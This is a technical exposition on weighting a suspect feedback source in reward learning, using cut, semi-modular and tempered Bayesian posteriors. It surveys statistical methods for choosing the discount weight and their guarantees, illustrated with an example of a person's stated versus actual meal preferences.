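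Two of Alice's meals show the problem. Suppose she prefers cake, and her meals are either all reliable or all random, with equal probability. She eats cake on a given day with probability 0.65. The probability that she eats it on both days is 0.445, which is higher than 0.65² = 0.4225. Cake on the first day makes it more likely that her meals are reliable, which raises the probability of cake on the second to about 0.685, and 0.65 × 0.685 ≈ 0.445.

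The losses do add up if the learner calculates each batch's feedback term from its current belief about θ, not from its original prior. Carmona and Nicholls prove that cut and semi-modular posteriors are then the same however the data are ordered or divided. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (Nicholls, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument of Bissiri and colleagues to such losses, showing that multiplying the prior by the exponential of minus the loss is still the best update.

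To benefit from this, a semi-modular learner has to keep its joint belief about w, θ and the copy between batches. If it discards the copy after the first month and starts the next with a fresh one, it loses the dependence between the copy and the reward, which changes the final belief about w. The result also assumes that η stays fixed rather than falling as meals accumulate.

A learner can update coherently while trusting the wrong source, so coherence doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that order coherence isn't an obvious requirement when the model is misspecified, but they still consider it desirable if the model treats observations as independent given its parameters.

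### Other routes between the cut and the full posterior

Raising the likelihood to a power before averaging over θ is only one way to go part of the way. Nicholls and colleagues also consider averaging first and then applying a power γ to the feedback term:

p_γ(w) ∝ p(w | Z) · p(Y | w)^γ.

This method needs no copy of θ. In the toast and cake example at γ = 0.5, it gives toast a probability of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the original method. But the feedback term can rarely be computed, and they saw no practical way to implement the idea.

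Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, propose an approximation. By Bayes' rule, for any value of θ,

p(Y | w) = p(θ | w) · p(Y | w, θ) / p(θ | Y, w).

One approximation finds, for each w, the θ that fits the suspect data best and replaces the denominator with a bell curve around it. In a study of viral infection and cervical cancer in 13 countries, its results were similar to those of the original method, and there was no clear statistical reason to prefer either. When θ is a single β, a reward learner can use a grid of β values instead, as it can for a cut posterior.

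The other alternative in *Valid belief updates* blurs the suspect data. The learner assumes that each recorded value is the original plus some error of typical size δ. At δ = 0 the result is the full posterior, and as δ grows it approaches the cut posterior. One advantage is that δ has the same units as the data. In the cancer study, using η = 0.1 predicted the cancer counts about as well as blurring them by 8, which is small relative to the median count of 162, even though η = 0.1 sounds like a severe discount. Blurring suits numerical ratings better than Alice's choices between toast and cake. For those, the natural equivalent is to assume that some records were swapped at random, which treats temptation as noise, just as a low β does.

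In the biased-source example, these three methods can produce exactly the same posteriors, but at different settings. The posterior with the smallest squared error for w comes from setting η = 0.026, γ = 0.26 or δ = 6.1, depending on the method. So a setting that works well with one method can't be reused with another.

The semi-modular posterior that Frazier and Nott proposed in their paper on posterior risk works differently. It is a linear pool, a weighted average of the two finished posteriors:

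p_ω(w, θ) = (1 − ω) · p_cut(w, θ) + ω · p(w, θ | Z, Y).

With ω = 0.5, toast has a probability of 0.62 after ten meals. That probability can't fall below 0.46, half its value under the cut, however many more cakes Alice eats. A fixed η above zero gives no such limit. If the two posteriors are far apart, the pooled belief has two peaks, so a learner can detect the conflict and recognize that it needs to ask. But with a fixed pool, the meals can never settle the matter, even when they are the better evidence.

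### One weight for each doubtful source

A learner with several suspect sources could give each its own weight:

p(w, θ̃₁, …, θ̃_J | Z, Y) ∝ p(w, θ̃₁, …, θ̃_J) · p(Z | w) · Π p(Y_j | w, θ̃_j)^η_j,

where the product runs over the J suspect sources. If the designer can only cut or keep each source, nine suspect sources give 512 combinations to compare. Continuous weights replace this list with a search over nine numbers, which can move gradually towards better values.

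*Scalable Semi-Modular Inference with Variational Meta-Posteriors* makes such a search practical by training a single neural network that takes a set of weights and returns an approximation to the corresponding posterior. The designer therefore doesn't have to refit the model for each combination of weights. One of the paper's examples has 30 potential cuts.

*Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* covers models that give each variable its own distribution and link the variables with a function called a copula. The copula is trusted and the distributions are suspect, so each distribution gets its own weight. At weight 1, the method estimates the copula from the data as the distribution describes them, and at weight 0 it uses only their ranks, which don't depend on the distribution. Intermediate weights mix the two. Reward learning has no obvious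 equivalent of the ranks, so a reward learner would probably raise the suspect source's likelihood to a power instead.

The paper's main application models stock market volatility together with the yields on safer (AAA) and riskier (BBB) corporate bonds. The chosen weights were 1.00 for volatility, 0.61 for the safer bonds and 0.00 for the riskier ones. This order matches how well each distribution fitted its own data, a difference that a single shared weight could not have reflected.

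Giving less weight to the part of a model suspected of error does not always improve every estimate. In a simulation with 100 data sets of 1,000 observations each, only the second of two distributions was wrong. Lowering its weight improved the estimates of that distribution and of the dependence between the variables, but worsened the estimate of the first distribution. At full weight, the model had underestimated the dependence, which limited how much error passed from the second distribution to the first. Overall fit was best when both weights were strictly between 0 and 1.

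Suppose two suspect feedback sources are equally precise, and one overstates Alice's taste for cake by as much as the other understates it. At equal weights, their errors cancel on average. If the designer recognises only one of the errors and cuts that source, the learned reward becomes biased, so the designer has to choose the weights together.

Separate weights also partly fix the problem that a single power discounts a source's evidence about every feature equally. A designer who distrusts Alice's meal choices only where sugar is involved could split them into two modules. The first would contain her choices between equally sweet dishes. The reward weight on sugar drops out of the likelihood for these choices, so they can keep full weight as evidence about price. The second would contain the rest, which get a low weight. This works only if Alice has made enough choices between equally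 sweet dishes and temptation plays no part in them.

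## Choosing the weight

The best weight depends on the size of the suspect source's error, which the designer seldom knows. Statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing η from data, but most deal with a single doubtful model. With two sources, η also moves the centre of the posterior, and a reward learner needs the value of η that brings its belief about w closest to what the person wants.

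### Rules for a single model

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) proposed SafeBayes, which chooses η by repeated prediction. As Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, describe it, the learner takes in the data one observation at a time and records how badly its current belief predicts the next one. The total loss is

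Σ E_η[−log p(Yᵢ | w)],

where E_η averages over rewards drawn from the tempered posterior given the first i − 1 observations. The learner repeats this for each candidate η and keeps the one with the lowest total. An ordinary predictive score would average the probabilities first and take the logarithm afterwards. Averaging the logarithms penalises a posterior that predicts well only by blending several rewards that each predict badly. Such blending is a symptom of misspecification that a lower η can sometimes cure.

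Alice's meals do not show this symptom, because a single reward that favours cake predicts them well. After i meals, the tempered posterior's loss on the next meal exceeds that of the best-fitting reward by about (1 + 1/η)/(2i). This gap shrinks as η rises, so SafeBayes would give the meals full weight.

Holmes and Walker, in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), match the amount of information gained. They compare the gain that the learner can expect from the real data at weight η with the gain it could expect at full weight if the model were right, and choose the η that makes the two equal. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) gives the details. The recommended measure of gain is the Fisher divergence, which depends on the slopes of the log-densities and is proportional to η². The rule is therefore

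η² = (expected gain if the model is right) / (expected gain from the real data),

with both gains taken at full weight. Data that are noisier than the model assumes produce a larger apparent gain, and η drops below 1. For Alice's meals, the best-fitting reward reproduces the share of cake days exactly. The two gains are equal and η is 1.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2019) instead match the width of the posterior to the real sampling error of the estimate. For a single parameter, let J be the average curvature of minus the log-likelihood for one observation and I the variance of its slope. The estimate from m observations has variance of about I/(mJ²), and the tempered posterior has variance of about 1/(ηmJ). The two variances are equal when η = J/I. Syring and Martin (2019) aim for the same match by simulation. They resample the data many times, refit the model to each sample, and adjust η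 until the 95% intervals contain their target in 95% of the samples.

These two rules can correct a miscount of the evidence. If a software fault stored every meal twice, the posterior would be too narrow by a factor of √2, and matching its width to the sampling error would give η = 1/2. A milder version of this problem occurs in reward learning when one person answers many similar questions in a row. But the rules calibrate intervals around the pseudo-true value, so Alice's learner would still have an interval around a reward that favours cake.

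In *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*, Lin, Tarp and Evans (2023) reject all these rules because they address a bias that more data do not reduce. The rules suit models whose posterior converges to the right value or whose errors are in the noise. A reward learner can still use one of these rules to correct for repeated or related answers, but it needs another way to set the discount for bias.

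### Checking simulated data against real data

Zafar and Nicholls needed a rule for choosing η in a model that groups historical uses of a word, such as "bank" or "bug", by meaning. The model takes so long to fit that SafeBayes and resampling were impractical, so they used a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. For each η, the analyst draws parameters from the tempered posterior, simulates a data set from each draw, and computes its log-likelihood under those parameters. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose log-likelihood is lower than that of the real data at the posterior mean. They choose the lowest η with a p-value of at least 10%.

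This η gave better predictions than ordinary Bayes in every example they tried, but they present the work as exploratory and say that counterexamples are easy to construct.

Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, found a large class of cases in linear models with Gaussian noise where the check cannot identify η. If the noise level is known and the prior is flat, tempering widens the posterior but does not change its mean, so the mean fits the real data equally well at every η. Simulated data differ from the predictions of the parameters that generated them only by noise, and the amount of noise does not depend on η either. The p-value is therefore the same for every η.

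If the noise level is unknown and has the standard uninformative prior, the p-value depends only on η and the numbers of observations and coefficients. An analyst could therefore work out the chosen weight before collecting any data, and it is usually the lowest candidate. In Le's simulations this was 0.1, and the resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as intervals based on held-out data.

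The proof does not cover the noisy-choice model, and Le notes that the exact result also fails under informative priors. The rule has a more basic problem when there are two sources. Alice's meals would pass such a check despite the temptation. A check on her statements can detect the influence of the meals, but if the model of the statements is sound, they always pass at η = 0, so choosing the lowest passing weight would produce a cut every time.

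A designer could reverse the rule and take the highest weight at which the statements still pass. Alice chose toast in 16 of 20 statements. At η = 0.02, the posterior peaks at a 64% chance of toast, which gives about a 10% chance of 16 or more toast choices. The reversed rule would therefore give a weight of about 0.02, and the learner would serve toast.

### Which data the score should predict

Carmona and Nicholls, in *Semi-Modular Inference*, choose the η with the highest expected log predictive density. They estimate this score in two ways, because the true distribution of new data is unknown. Leave-one-out cross-validation leaves out each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and records the log probability of the omitted observation. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) needs only one fit. For each observation, it takes the log of the posterior mean likelihood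 and subtracts the posterior variance of the log-likelihood to correct for having used that observation in the fit. The two estimates agreed well in their examples.

Both estimates require choosing which data to predict. Carmona and Nicholls demonstrate this with a study of human papilloma virus (HPV) and cervical cancer in 13 populations. A survey in each population recorded how many of the women tested had the virus. The trusted model treats this number as a binomial count, with the population's infection rate as its parameter. The suspect model treats the number of cancer cases as a Poisson count whose log rate increases linearly with the infection rate.

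The best weight was 0 (the cut) for predicting the survey counts and 1 (full Bayes) for predicting the cancer counts. At full weight, the estimated infection rates can shift to suit the cancer formula, which improves the fit to the cancer counts but makes the infection estimates worse.

The same choice applies to Alice's learner. The table gives the expected log probability of one more observation if her habits stay the same and the learner predicts from the peak of its posterior. Higher numbers, closer to zero, are better.

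| New observation | η = 0 | η = 0.05 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | −0.50 | −0.68 | −1.22 |
| A meal | −1.33 | −0.71 | −0.50 |

Scoring the weights on her statements favors the cut, while scoring them on her meals favors full weight. Summing the scores over all the data would also favor full weight, because there are 365 meals and only 20 statements. A designer who runs standard cross-validation on the combined data may therefore conclude that the suspect source needs no discount.

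The designer should score the weight η on held-out trusted feedback. If the learner predicts Alice's meals well under some η, that shows only that it can forecast what she will eat, and the designer already doubts that what she eats is a good guide to what she wants. Scoring on trusted feedback still assumes that the designer has trusted the right source.

Held-out statements also can't test everything that η affects. If they all compare dishes at the same price, their score does not depend on the price weight, even though η controls how strongly the meals influence the estimate of that weight. The designer would then choose η based on how far the meals can be trusted about sugar, and the learner would use the same η for price.

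### Why predictions may not depend on the weight

McLatchie and colleagues find that the power hardly affects a single model's predictions outside small samples. They point out that the search for the best power therefore has no clear answer.

In simulations with small samples, leave-one-out cross-validation mostly chose either a power of zero, which ignores the data, or an infinite power, which ignores the uncertainty.

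The large-sample result holds only partly when η balances two sources. If the sources conflict, changing η moves the centre of the posterior, and predictions depend on η however much data there is. The figures in the table for Alice would be the same with ten times as many statements and meals. If the sources agree, the centre does not move and the score is nearly flat, but the choice of η then has little effect on predictions. A flat score is misleading when the sources conflict on a feature that the held-out feedback does not involve.

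The tendency to select extreme weights probably carries over to reward learning. Even when Carmona and Nicholls calculated the score from the known true distribution, the best weight was still 0 or 1 in almost two thirds of their simulated data sets. Noise in an estimated score can shift the choice in either direction.

### Giving the weight a prior

A Bayesian might prefer to treat η as one more unknown, give it a prior, and learn it together with w:

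p(w, η | Z, Y) ∝ p(w) · p(η) · p(Z | w) · p(Y | w)^η.

This does not work. Suppose Alice chose toast in 4 of 20 comparisons and ate it on 73 of 365 days. Her statements and meals agree, so there is no reason to discount the meals. But even under the best-fitting reward, the probability of that exact sequence of meals is about e^−183. Raising a probability below 1 to a lower power always makes it larger, so the formula gives the most weight to values of η near zero. With a flat prior on η, its posterior mean is about 0.005.

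If the learner stores only the number of toast days, the likelihood includes an extra factor equal to the number of orders in which they could have occurred. This factor is a very large constant, and it raises the mean of η to about 0.2, even though the two records carry the same information about the reward. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) objects to the naive formula because a constant factor in a likelihood should never affect the conclusions.

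The remedy is to divide by a normalising constant, which makes the tempered belief a proper distribution for each η:

p_η(w | Y) = p(w) · p(Y | w)^η / c(η), where c(η) = ∫ p(w) p(Y | w)^η dw.

If the likelihood is multiplied by k, the factor k^η appears in both the numerator and c(η) and cancels. As *ANPP* (2024) explains, normalising also separates the joint prior into a prior for η and a prior for w given η. Statisticians call it the normalized power prior. The posterior for the weight is then

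p(η | Z, Y) ∝ p(η) · ∫ p(Z | w) p_η(w | Y) dw.

The integral is the probability the learner would assign to the trusted data after learning only from the tempered suspect data. The normalized power prior therefore gives a kind of predictive score on trusted feedback, which is what is needed for reward learning.

Its weakness is that it provides very little information about η. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) applied it in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* to two trials that compared the same two drugs for a bowel infection. The estimated effects were almost identical, 0.15 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard error of 0.06. The posterior for η nevertheless hardly differed from its flat prior. They prove that if the prior on η is flat and the estimates match exactly, the mean of η can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.6, however large the new trial is, so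 the method can never pool the trials completely, although it can discount the historical data completely.

*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to generalized linear models, which include the Bradley-Terry model. As both data sets grow in proportion, η goes to zero if their estimates differ by any fixed amount, but it does not go to one even if they agree perfectly.

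Pawel and colleagues suggest that this is because two data sets give only one observation of how far apart data sets tend to be, and adding patients to either doesn't change that.

Discounting a conflicting source too little is more dangerous for a reward learner than discounting it too much. Suppose that in the earlier Gaussian example the trusted average is 0 and the suspect average is 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for η peaks at 0.024, close to the best weight of 1/51, but its long tail pulls the mean up to 0.39. A learner that averages over this posterior estimates w at 0.64, compared with 0.89 at full weight and 0.14 at the best weight.

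The prior on η therefore needs as much thought as η itself. Shen and colleagues ask the analyst to name the largest discrepancy they would tolerate, and to describe the posterior they would want for η at that discrepancy and when there is no discrepancy. They then find the prior that comes closest to producing both posteriors, which is often very different from a flat prior. Pawel and colleagues mention the simpler option of using the single η that makes the trusted data most probable. This allows complete pooling, and in the Gaussian example it gives η = 0.024.

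### Learning the weight from held-out feedback

Lee and colleagues generalize this idea. They split the data into a training set and a calibration set, compute how well the tempered posterior from the training set predicts the calibration set, and use the result as a likelihood for η, which they multiply by a prior to get a posterior for η. The normalized power prior is the special case in which the suspect data are the training set and the trusted data are the calibration set.

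The calibration set can enter in two ways. *Product calibration* predicts each calibration observation separately and multiplies the probabilities. It aims at the best predictions, and its posterior for η narrows as the calibration set grows. *Pooled calibration* predicts the whole set jointly:

∫ p(calibration data | w) p_η(w | training data) dw.

With a large calibration set, this becomes proportional to the tempered posterior's density at the pseudo-true w of the calibration data. If those data come from a sound trusted source, that w is the person's reward. Pooled calibration is therefore closer to the reward learner's aim. But its posterior for η stays wide however much calibration data there is, because pooled calibration measures only the density at that one value of w.

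Lee and colleagues tested both methods on simulated sequences in which the fitted model assumed the same noise in the trusted and the suspect measurements. Each of 100 data sets had 60 blocks, 10 for training and 50 for calibration. They scored η on trusted measurements only and then refitted the model to all 60 blocks. The learned weights generally predicted new trusted data better than either the cut posterior or full Bayes when the suspect measurements had less noise than the trusted ones, but full Bayes was better when the noise was the same. Designers of a reward learner will rarely have five times as much trusted feedback for calibration as for training.

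Their real application was the model of word meanings, which has only one source. WAIC had given η = 1 for all ten data sets, because it is unreliable when the log-likelihood varies a lot over the posterior. Product calibration gave η of about 0.25 for the word "bank" and improved the prediction of held-out text. With the weights chosen by product calibration, the model identified word meanings more accurately than with those from Zafar and Nicholls's check in four data sets, less accurately in four and equally well in two.

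Choosing a weight by how well it predicts data can make other inferences worse. For the word "bug", product calibration selected η = 0.3, which gave an error of 0.330 in identifying meanings, compared with 0.300 for ordinary Bayes and 0.265 at η = 0.4. The selection was based on predicting which words would appear near "bug", but the researchers wanted to know what "bug" meant. Similarly, in reward learning, a weight that predicts a person's answers well may not lead to good actions under the inferred reward.

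### The closest precedent: trials and health records

Medical researchers face nearly the same problem when they combine randomised trials with health records. Trials give trustworthy evidence about a treatment but are usually small. Health records are plentiful, but unrecorded differences between patients can bias them. Lin and colleagues model both sources with a shared set of treatment-effect parameters and raise the likelihood of the records to a power η. They try values of η between 0 and 1, estimate the expected log predictive density at each one from the trial data alone, and keep the value with the highest estimate.

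They tested this on simulated data in which an unrecorded factor affected both who took the drug and how they fared. For each level of that factor's influence, they simulated 500 data sets, each with 500 trial patients and 1,000 records.

| Hidden influence | Average η | Reduction in mean squared error | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 54% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 43% | 91% |
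| 0.5 | 0.27 | 14% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 10% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1% | 72% |

The reduction is relative to the trial alone, which detected the effect 57% of the time. The chosen weight fell as the bias grew, and on average the records never made the estimate worse. The last column overstates the benefit, because at the strongest influence the chance of detection rose by 15 percentage points even though the estimate was hardly more accurate. The hidden factor raised both use of the drug and the outcome, so the remaining bias probably pushed the estimate in the direction of the true effect.

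Lin and colleagues also prove that if the bias is fixed, or shrinks more slowly than the records' sampling error, the chosen η tends to zero as the data grow, and the estimate becomes as accurate as one from the trial alone. If the bias shrinks at least as fast as the sampling error, η does not converge to any value.

They then applied the method to PIONEER 6, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide in 3,183 people. In the trial alone, the drug lowered the one-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death by 1.32 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 2.71 to an increase of 0.06. Adding matched insurance records of both treated and untreated patients, with an average η of 0.6, gave a reduction of 1.33 points, with an interval from a reduction of 2.41 to a reduction of 0.19. This interval was about a fifth narrower and excluded zero. No theorem guarantees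 that such intervals contain the true effect 95% of the time, but in the simulations they contained the true average effect in 91% to 98% of data sets.

A reward learner can copy most of this design, using trusted comparisons in place of the trial, but there is less reason to trust them. Random assignment removes hidden differences between treated and untreated patients on average, while nothing comparable guarantees that Alice's statements reflect what she wants.

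### A procedure for a reward learner

These results suggest the following steps for a learner with one trusted and one suspect source.

1. Hold out part of the trusted feedback. It should resemble the decisions that the learner will face and involve every feature on which the suspect source might mislead. If a person gave several related answers in one sitting, hold them out together.
2. Keep all the suspect data in the training set. In the Gaussian example the best weight depends on m but not on n, so holding out trusted answers does not change it.
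3. Fit the posterior at η = 0 and at weights that make ηm equal to 1, 2, 4 and so on up to m. An evenly spaced list can miss the useful range, which ends at 0.047 in the Gaussian example.
4. Compute the average log probability of the held-out trusted answers at each weight. Repeat with other parts held out and average the results.
5. Take the lowest weight whose score is within one standard error of the best. This guards against overshooting, which is usually the costlier mistake when the suspect source is the worse of the two.
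6. Refit with all the trusted feedback. Store α = ηm/(1 − η), the number of observations that the source may count for, and recalculate η = α/(α + m) as suspect data accumulate.

### When trusted labels are few

The procedure needs enough held-out answers to tell the weights apart, but a few are enough when the conflict is severe. In Alice's case, the cut posterior beats full weight by an average of 0.72 per held-out statement, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. With eight statements, the expected difference is therefore about two standard errors from zero.

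The conflict in the Gaussian example is harder to detect because each trusted observation is noisy. The cut scores only 0.08 better than full weight per held-out observation, and the difference reaches two standard errors at about 140 observations. With 25 held-out observations, full weight gets the better score about one time in six, although its mean squared error is five times the cut's. Distinguishing the best weight from the cut would take about 3,000 held-out observations, and a designer with that many trusted observations would hardly need the suspect source.

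In such cases step 5 usually returns a weight of zero, because no score can be distinguished from noise. The learner then loses the suspect data when they could help most. Choosing the weight with the best score has the opposite risk, since a few lucky answers can lead to full weight. Choosing the η that makes the trusted data most probable also carries this risk, and in the Gaussian example it gives full weight in about 9% of data sets.

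A simple test for conflict also fails when there are few labels. Lin and colleagues describe a common practice called test-then-pool, in which analysts combine two data sets unless a test finds a significant difference between them. With a small trial, the test seldom finds one, and the analysts pool biased data. Suppose Alice made only five statements and chose toast in three. If her true rate were the 20% seen in her meals, she would choose toast three or more times in 5.8% of such samples. A test at the 5% level would therefore find no significant difference, and the learner would pool the data and serve cake. If she had chosen toast in 12 of 20 statements, the same test would clearly reject pooling.

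Data from other users might fill the gap, although more suspect data from the same user cannot. If an assistant serves many users, each supplies one difference between what they say and what they do. The average squared difference, minus the part due to sampling error, estimates the typical squared offset d² that the formula for η* requires. Suppose offsets vary between users with a typical size of 1, and each user provides as much data as in the Gaussian example. An estimate of d² from one user then has a standard error of about 1.7, which makes it useless. With 50 users the standard error falls to 0.24, which is precise enough because even a twofold error in the weight does little harm. A new user with five statements could start from that weight, provided their temptations are about as strong as other people's. Without other users, or calibration tasks with known rewards, the designer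 has to set α by judgement.

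## Statistical guarantees for tempered and cut posteriors

Statisticians have proved several results about how cut, semi-modular and tempered posteriors behave when data are plentiful. These results cover parameters in general, so they apply to rewards if certain conditions hold on the trusted model, the size of the suspect model's error, and whether the designer fixed the weight in advance or chose it from the data.

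### When the cut finds the true reward

Frazier and Nott first consider a suspect model that is badly wrong. The trusted model is correct at the true reward w₀, but no value of θ makes the suspect model match the suspect data at w₀. They prove that the cut posterior's probability for any small region around w₀ approaches one as data accumulate. The full posterior instead concentrates around its own pseudo-true value, so its probability for any region around w₀ that excludes that value approaches zero.

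In the proof, the posterior probability of all rewards far from w₀ is a ratio. The numerator averages the likelihood over those rewards, and the denominator averages it over all rewards. When both are divided by the likelihood of w₀, the numerator falls exponentially with the number of trusted observations. The denominator falls more slowly because the prior gives some probability to rewards near w₀, so the ratio goes to zero. The same argument applies to the full posterior, with the pseudo-true value in place of w₀.

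The cut posterior concentrates on the true reward only if the trusted data can distinguish any two rewards and the trusted model, including its β, is correct. Alice's statements cannot identify her price weight if they all compare dishes at the same price. If the trusted model is wrong, the cut posterior concentrates just as tightly on a wrong reward.

The full posterior can still recover the true w when the suspect model is wrong. In the Gaussian example, this happens when the suspect data is unbiased and the learner only assumes the wrong amount of noise in it. A cut would then discard useful data without correcting any bias.

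### Whether the cut's intervals can be trusted

A 95% credible region contains 95% of the posterior probability, and its coverage is how often it contains its target over repeated experiments. Pompe and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, derive the normal distribution that the cut posterior approaches and compare it with the sampling error of the corresponding two-stage estimate, which can differ from it.

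The first is misspecification, which can also give ordinary posteriors the wrong coverage, as *Variational bagging* (2025) notes. A cut doesn't correct misspecification in the trusted model. If the trusted noise in the Gaussian example has a standard deviation of 2 but the learner assumes 1, the cut posterior's 95% interval for w contains the true value only 67% of the time.

The second reason can apply even when each model is correct on its own. If both sources record the same occasions, their errors may be correlated, and the cut posterior ignores this. Suppose Alice rates a dish in words and through her behaviour on each of n days. Both ratings have a noise variance of 1, and the behavioural ratings also have a constant offset b. With flat priors, the cut posterior gives b a variance of 2/n. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the actual sampling variance is 1/n, and the 95% interval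 contains b 99.4% of the time. At a correlation of −0.5, the variance is 3/n and coverage falls to 89%. The interval for w is unaffected because it uses only the trusted verbal ratings.

Pompe and Jacob's remedy replaces posterior sampling with repeated optimisation. Each draw has three steps:

1. Give every trusted observation a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and find the w that maximises the weighted log-likelihood plus a term for the prior.
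2. Give the suspect observations new random weights. If the two sources record the same occasions, reuse the weights from the first step.
3. Holding w at the value just found, find the θ that maximises the suspect source's weighted log-likelihood plus its own prior term.

The spread of the draws reflects the real sampling error. Pompe and Jacob prove that regions built from these draws have correct coverage in large samples if the likelihoods are smooth and the two data sets grow in proportion. Reusing the weights preserves the correlation between the sources.

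In the study of HPV and cervical cancer, the bootstrap gave much larger regions for the cancer formula's parameters than the cut posterior did, and the predictive score on left-out data improved from −9.22 to −6.27. However, 13 populations may be too few for a large-sample result to apply. In a study of job training, the bootstrap interval for the effect on income was narrower than the cut posterior's.

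In reward learning, the method is poorly suited to discrete parameters, such as a switch between reliable and random meals. The theorem also assumes that occasions are independent, so a designer should probably give related answers from one sitting a single shared weight. The regions cover the pseudo-true values, so if the trusted model is wrong, they can cover a wrong reward at the stated rate.

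### Errors too small to detect

Frazier and Nott's main results concern a suspect model that is only slightly wrong, which they represent by letting the error shrink as the data grow. With n observations from each source, the true distribution of the data is the model's distribution multiplied by

1 + h/√n,

where h is a function of the data that sets the direction and size of the error. They assume that this error does not bias the trusted estimate. Sampling error also shrinks like 1/√n, so bias and noise stay comparable however large n becomes. A fixed error would eventually become obvious, and one that shrank faster would stop mattering.

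The Gaussian example shows why this is the difficult range. The cut and full posteriors are equally accurate at the break-even offset of 0.42 found earlier. The difference between the two averages also has a standard error of 0.42, so a 5% significance test for conflict detects that offset only 17% of the time. With a hundred times as much data, the test would almost always detect an offset of 0.42, but the break-even offset would fall to 0.042, which the test would again detect 17% of the time.

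In this setting, Frazier and Nott prove that the cut posterior's mean for w has no bias in the limit and that its intervals for w have correct coverage. The full posterior has a smaller variance but a bias of unknown size.

### A pool that beats the cut

Their remedy is the weighted average of the two posteriors described earlier, with the full posterior's share ω chosen from the data:

ω = min{1, γ / (n · ‖w̄_cut − w̄_full‖²)}.

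Here w̄_cut and w̄_full are the means of the cut and full posteriors, γ is a positive constant, and the loss function sets the weight of each direction in the squared distance. For squared error, one simple choice is to replace γ/n with the total variance of the cut posterior minus that of the full posterior.

The pool moves the cut posterior's estimate towards the full posterior's by ω times the gap between them. When ω is below 1, this movement is inversely proportional to the gap, so the suspect source has less influence the more it disagrees with the trusted one. In the Gaussian example, if the trusted average is 0 and the suspect average is 1, ω is 0.18 and the pooled estimate is 0.16.

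Frazier and Nott prove that for errors of order 1/√n, the pooled mean has no greater expected loss than the cut posterior's mean, whatever the direction and size of the error. The cut posterior's mean is inadmissible, meaning that another estimator does at least as well in every case and better in some. This doesn't guarantee that the pooled mean is better on every data set or for every component of w.

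The result depends on the extra variance of the cut posterior over the full posterior in each direction, weighted by how much the loss counts that direction. The sum of these weighted variances must be more than twice the largest one, which requires at least three directions if they are all equal. The result also requires γ to be small enough. Frazier and Nott state the condition for all the parameters together, but the two posteriors differ about θ only because they differ about w. Only the reward weights therefore count towards the minimum of three, and giving the suspect source more parameters doesn't help. The condition also fails if the trusted data contain very little information about one weight, because that direction then accounts for most of the sum.

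The proof writes the pooled estimate's squared error as the cut estimate's squared error, plus a penalty for moving away from the cut estimate, minus a gain from moving in a useful direction. Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions, gives a lower bound on the gain. When the condition holds, the gain exceeds the penalty for any γ in the permitted range.

The table gives the mean squared error per reward weight from using the simple weight in the Gaussian example, first with one reward weight and then with five. Each of the five has its own trusted and suspect averages, with the same precision and offset as in the original example.

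| Offset | Cut | Full posterior | Pool, one weight | Pool, five weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.018 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| 0.42 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.141 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.808 | 0.230 | 0.155 |

With one reward weight, the pool is worse than the cut at an offset of 1, so the theorem's condition on dimension matters. The pool is better at every offset when there are five weights, though only slightly when the offset is large. The theorem does not cover a learner that infers only two weights, such as Alice's weights for sugar and price.

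The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Frazier and Nott simulated a model in which one group was an outlier and chose the pool's weight for that group's noise parameter alone. With ten measurements per group, the pool's error was 17% below the cut's and 37% below the full posterior's. With five measurements per group and a more extreme outlier, the full posterior's error was more than 800 times the cut's. The pool gave the full posterior no weight in that case, so it matched the cut.

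Frazier and Nott's guarantee that the pool also beats the full posterior requires the full posterior's squared bias to exceed the cut's by at least the cut's total extra variance. In the Gaussian example, this means an offset of at least 0.42. Under this condition, the cut already does at least as well as the full posterior, and the pool does at least as well as the cut. With a smaller offset, the full posterior can be best, as in the first row of the table, and the learner cannot determine from the data which case applies.

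If the suspect model is badly wrong, the gap between the posterior means does not close as data accumulate, so the weight ω falls to zero and the pool becomes the cut posterior. A pool with a fixed weight lacks this protection.

These guarantees apply to the estimate of w, but the pooled posterior's credible regions do not have correct coverage. Frazier and Nott define risk as the average loss over the whole posterior, but their proof uses only the loss at the posterior mean and so leaves out the spread, which can be large. When the averages are 0 and 1, the pooled posterior has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the cut posterior. The pooled posterior is therefore not necessarily the safer choice for a learner that acts on the whole distribution.

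The result also depends on which errors the loss counts. In the archaeological study, a weight chosen for the effect of settlement size on manuring led to a full cut, while weights chosen for five other parameters ranged from 0.2 to 1. For a reward learner, the loss should reflect which errors in w would lead to bad actions. Frazier and Nott leave open whether their results extend to the original semi-modular posterior, which raises the suspect likelihood to a power.

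### What a fixed power guarantees

For a single source, Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016) prove in *Bayesian fractional posteriors* that for any fixed power below 1, the tempered posterior concentrates around the pseudo-true value if the prior gives enough probability to parameters that make similar predictions. The ordinary posterior also needs a limit on the complexity of the set of candidate parameters, and they give a counterexample showing that this condition cannot be dropped in general.

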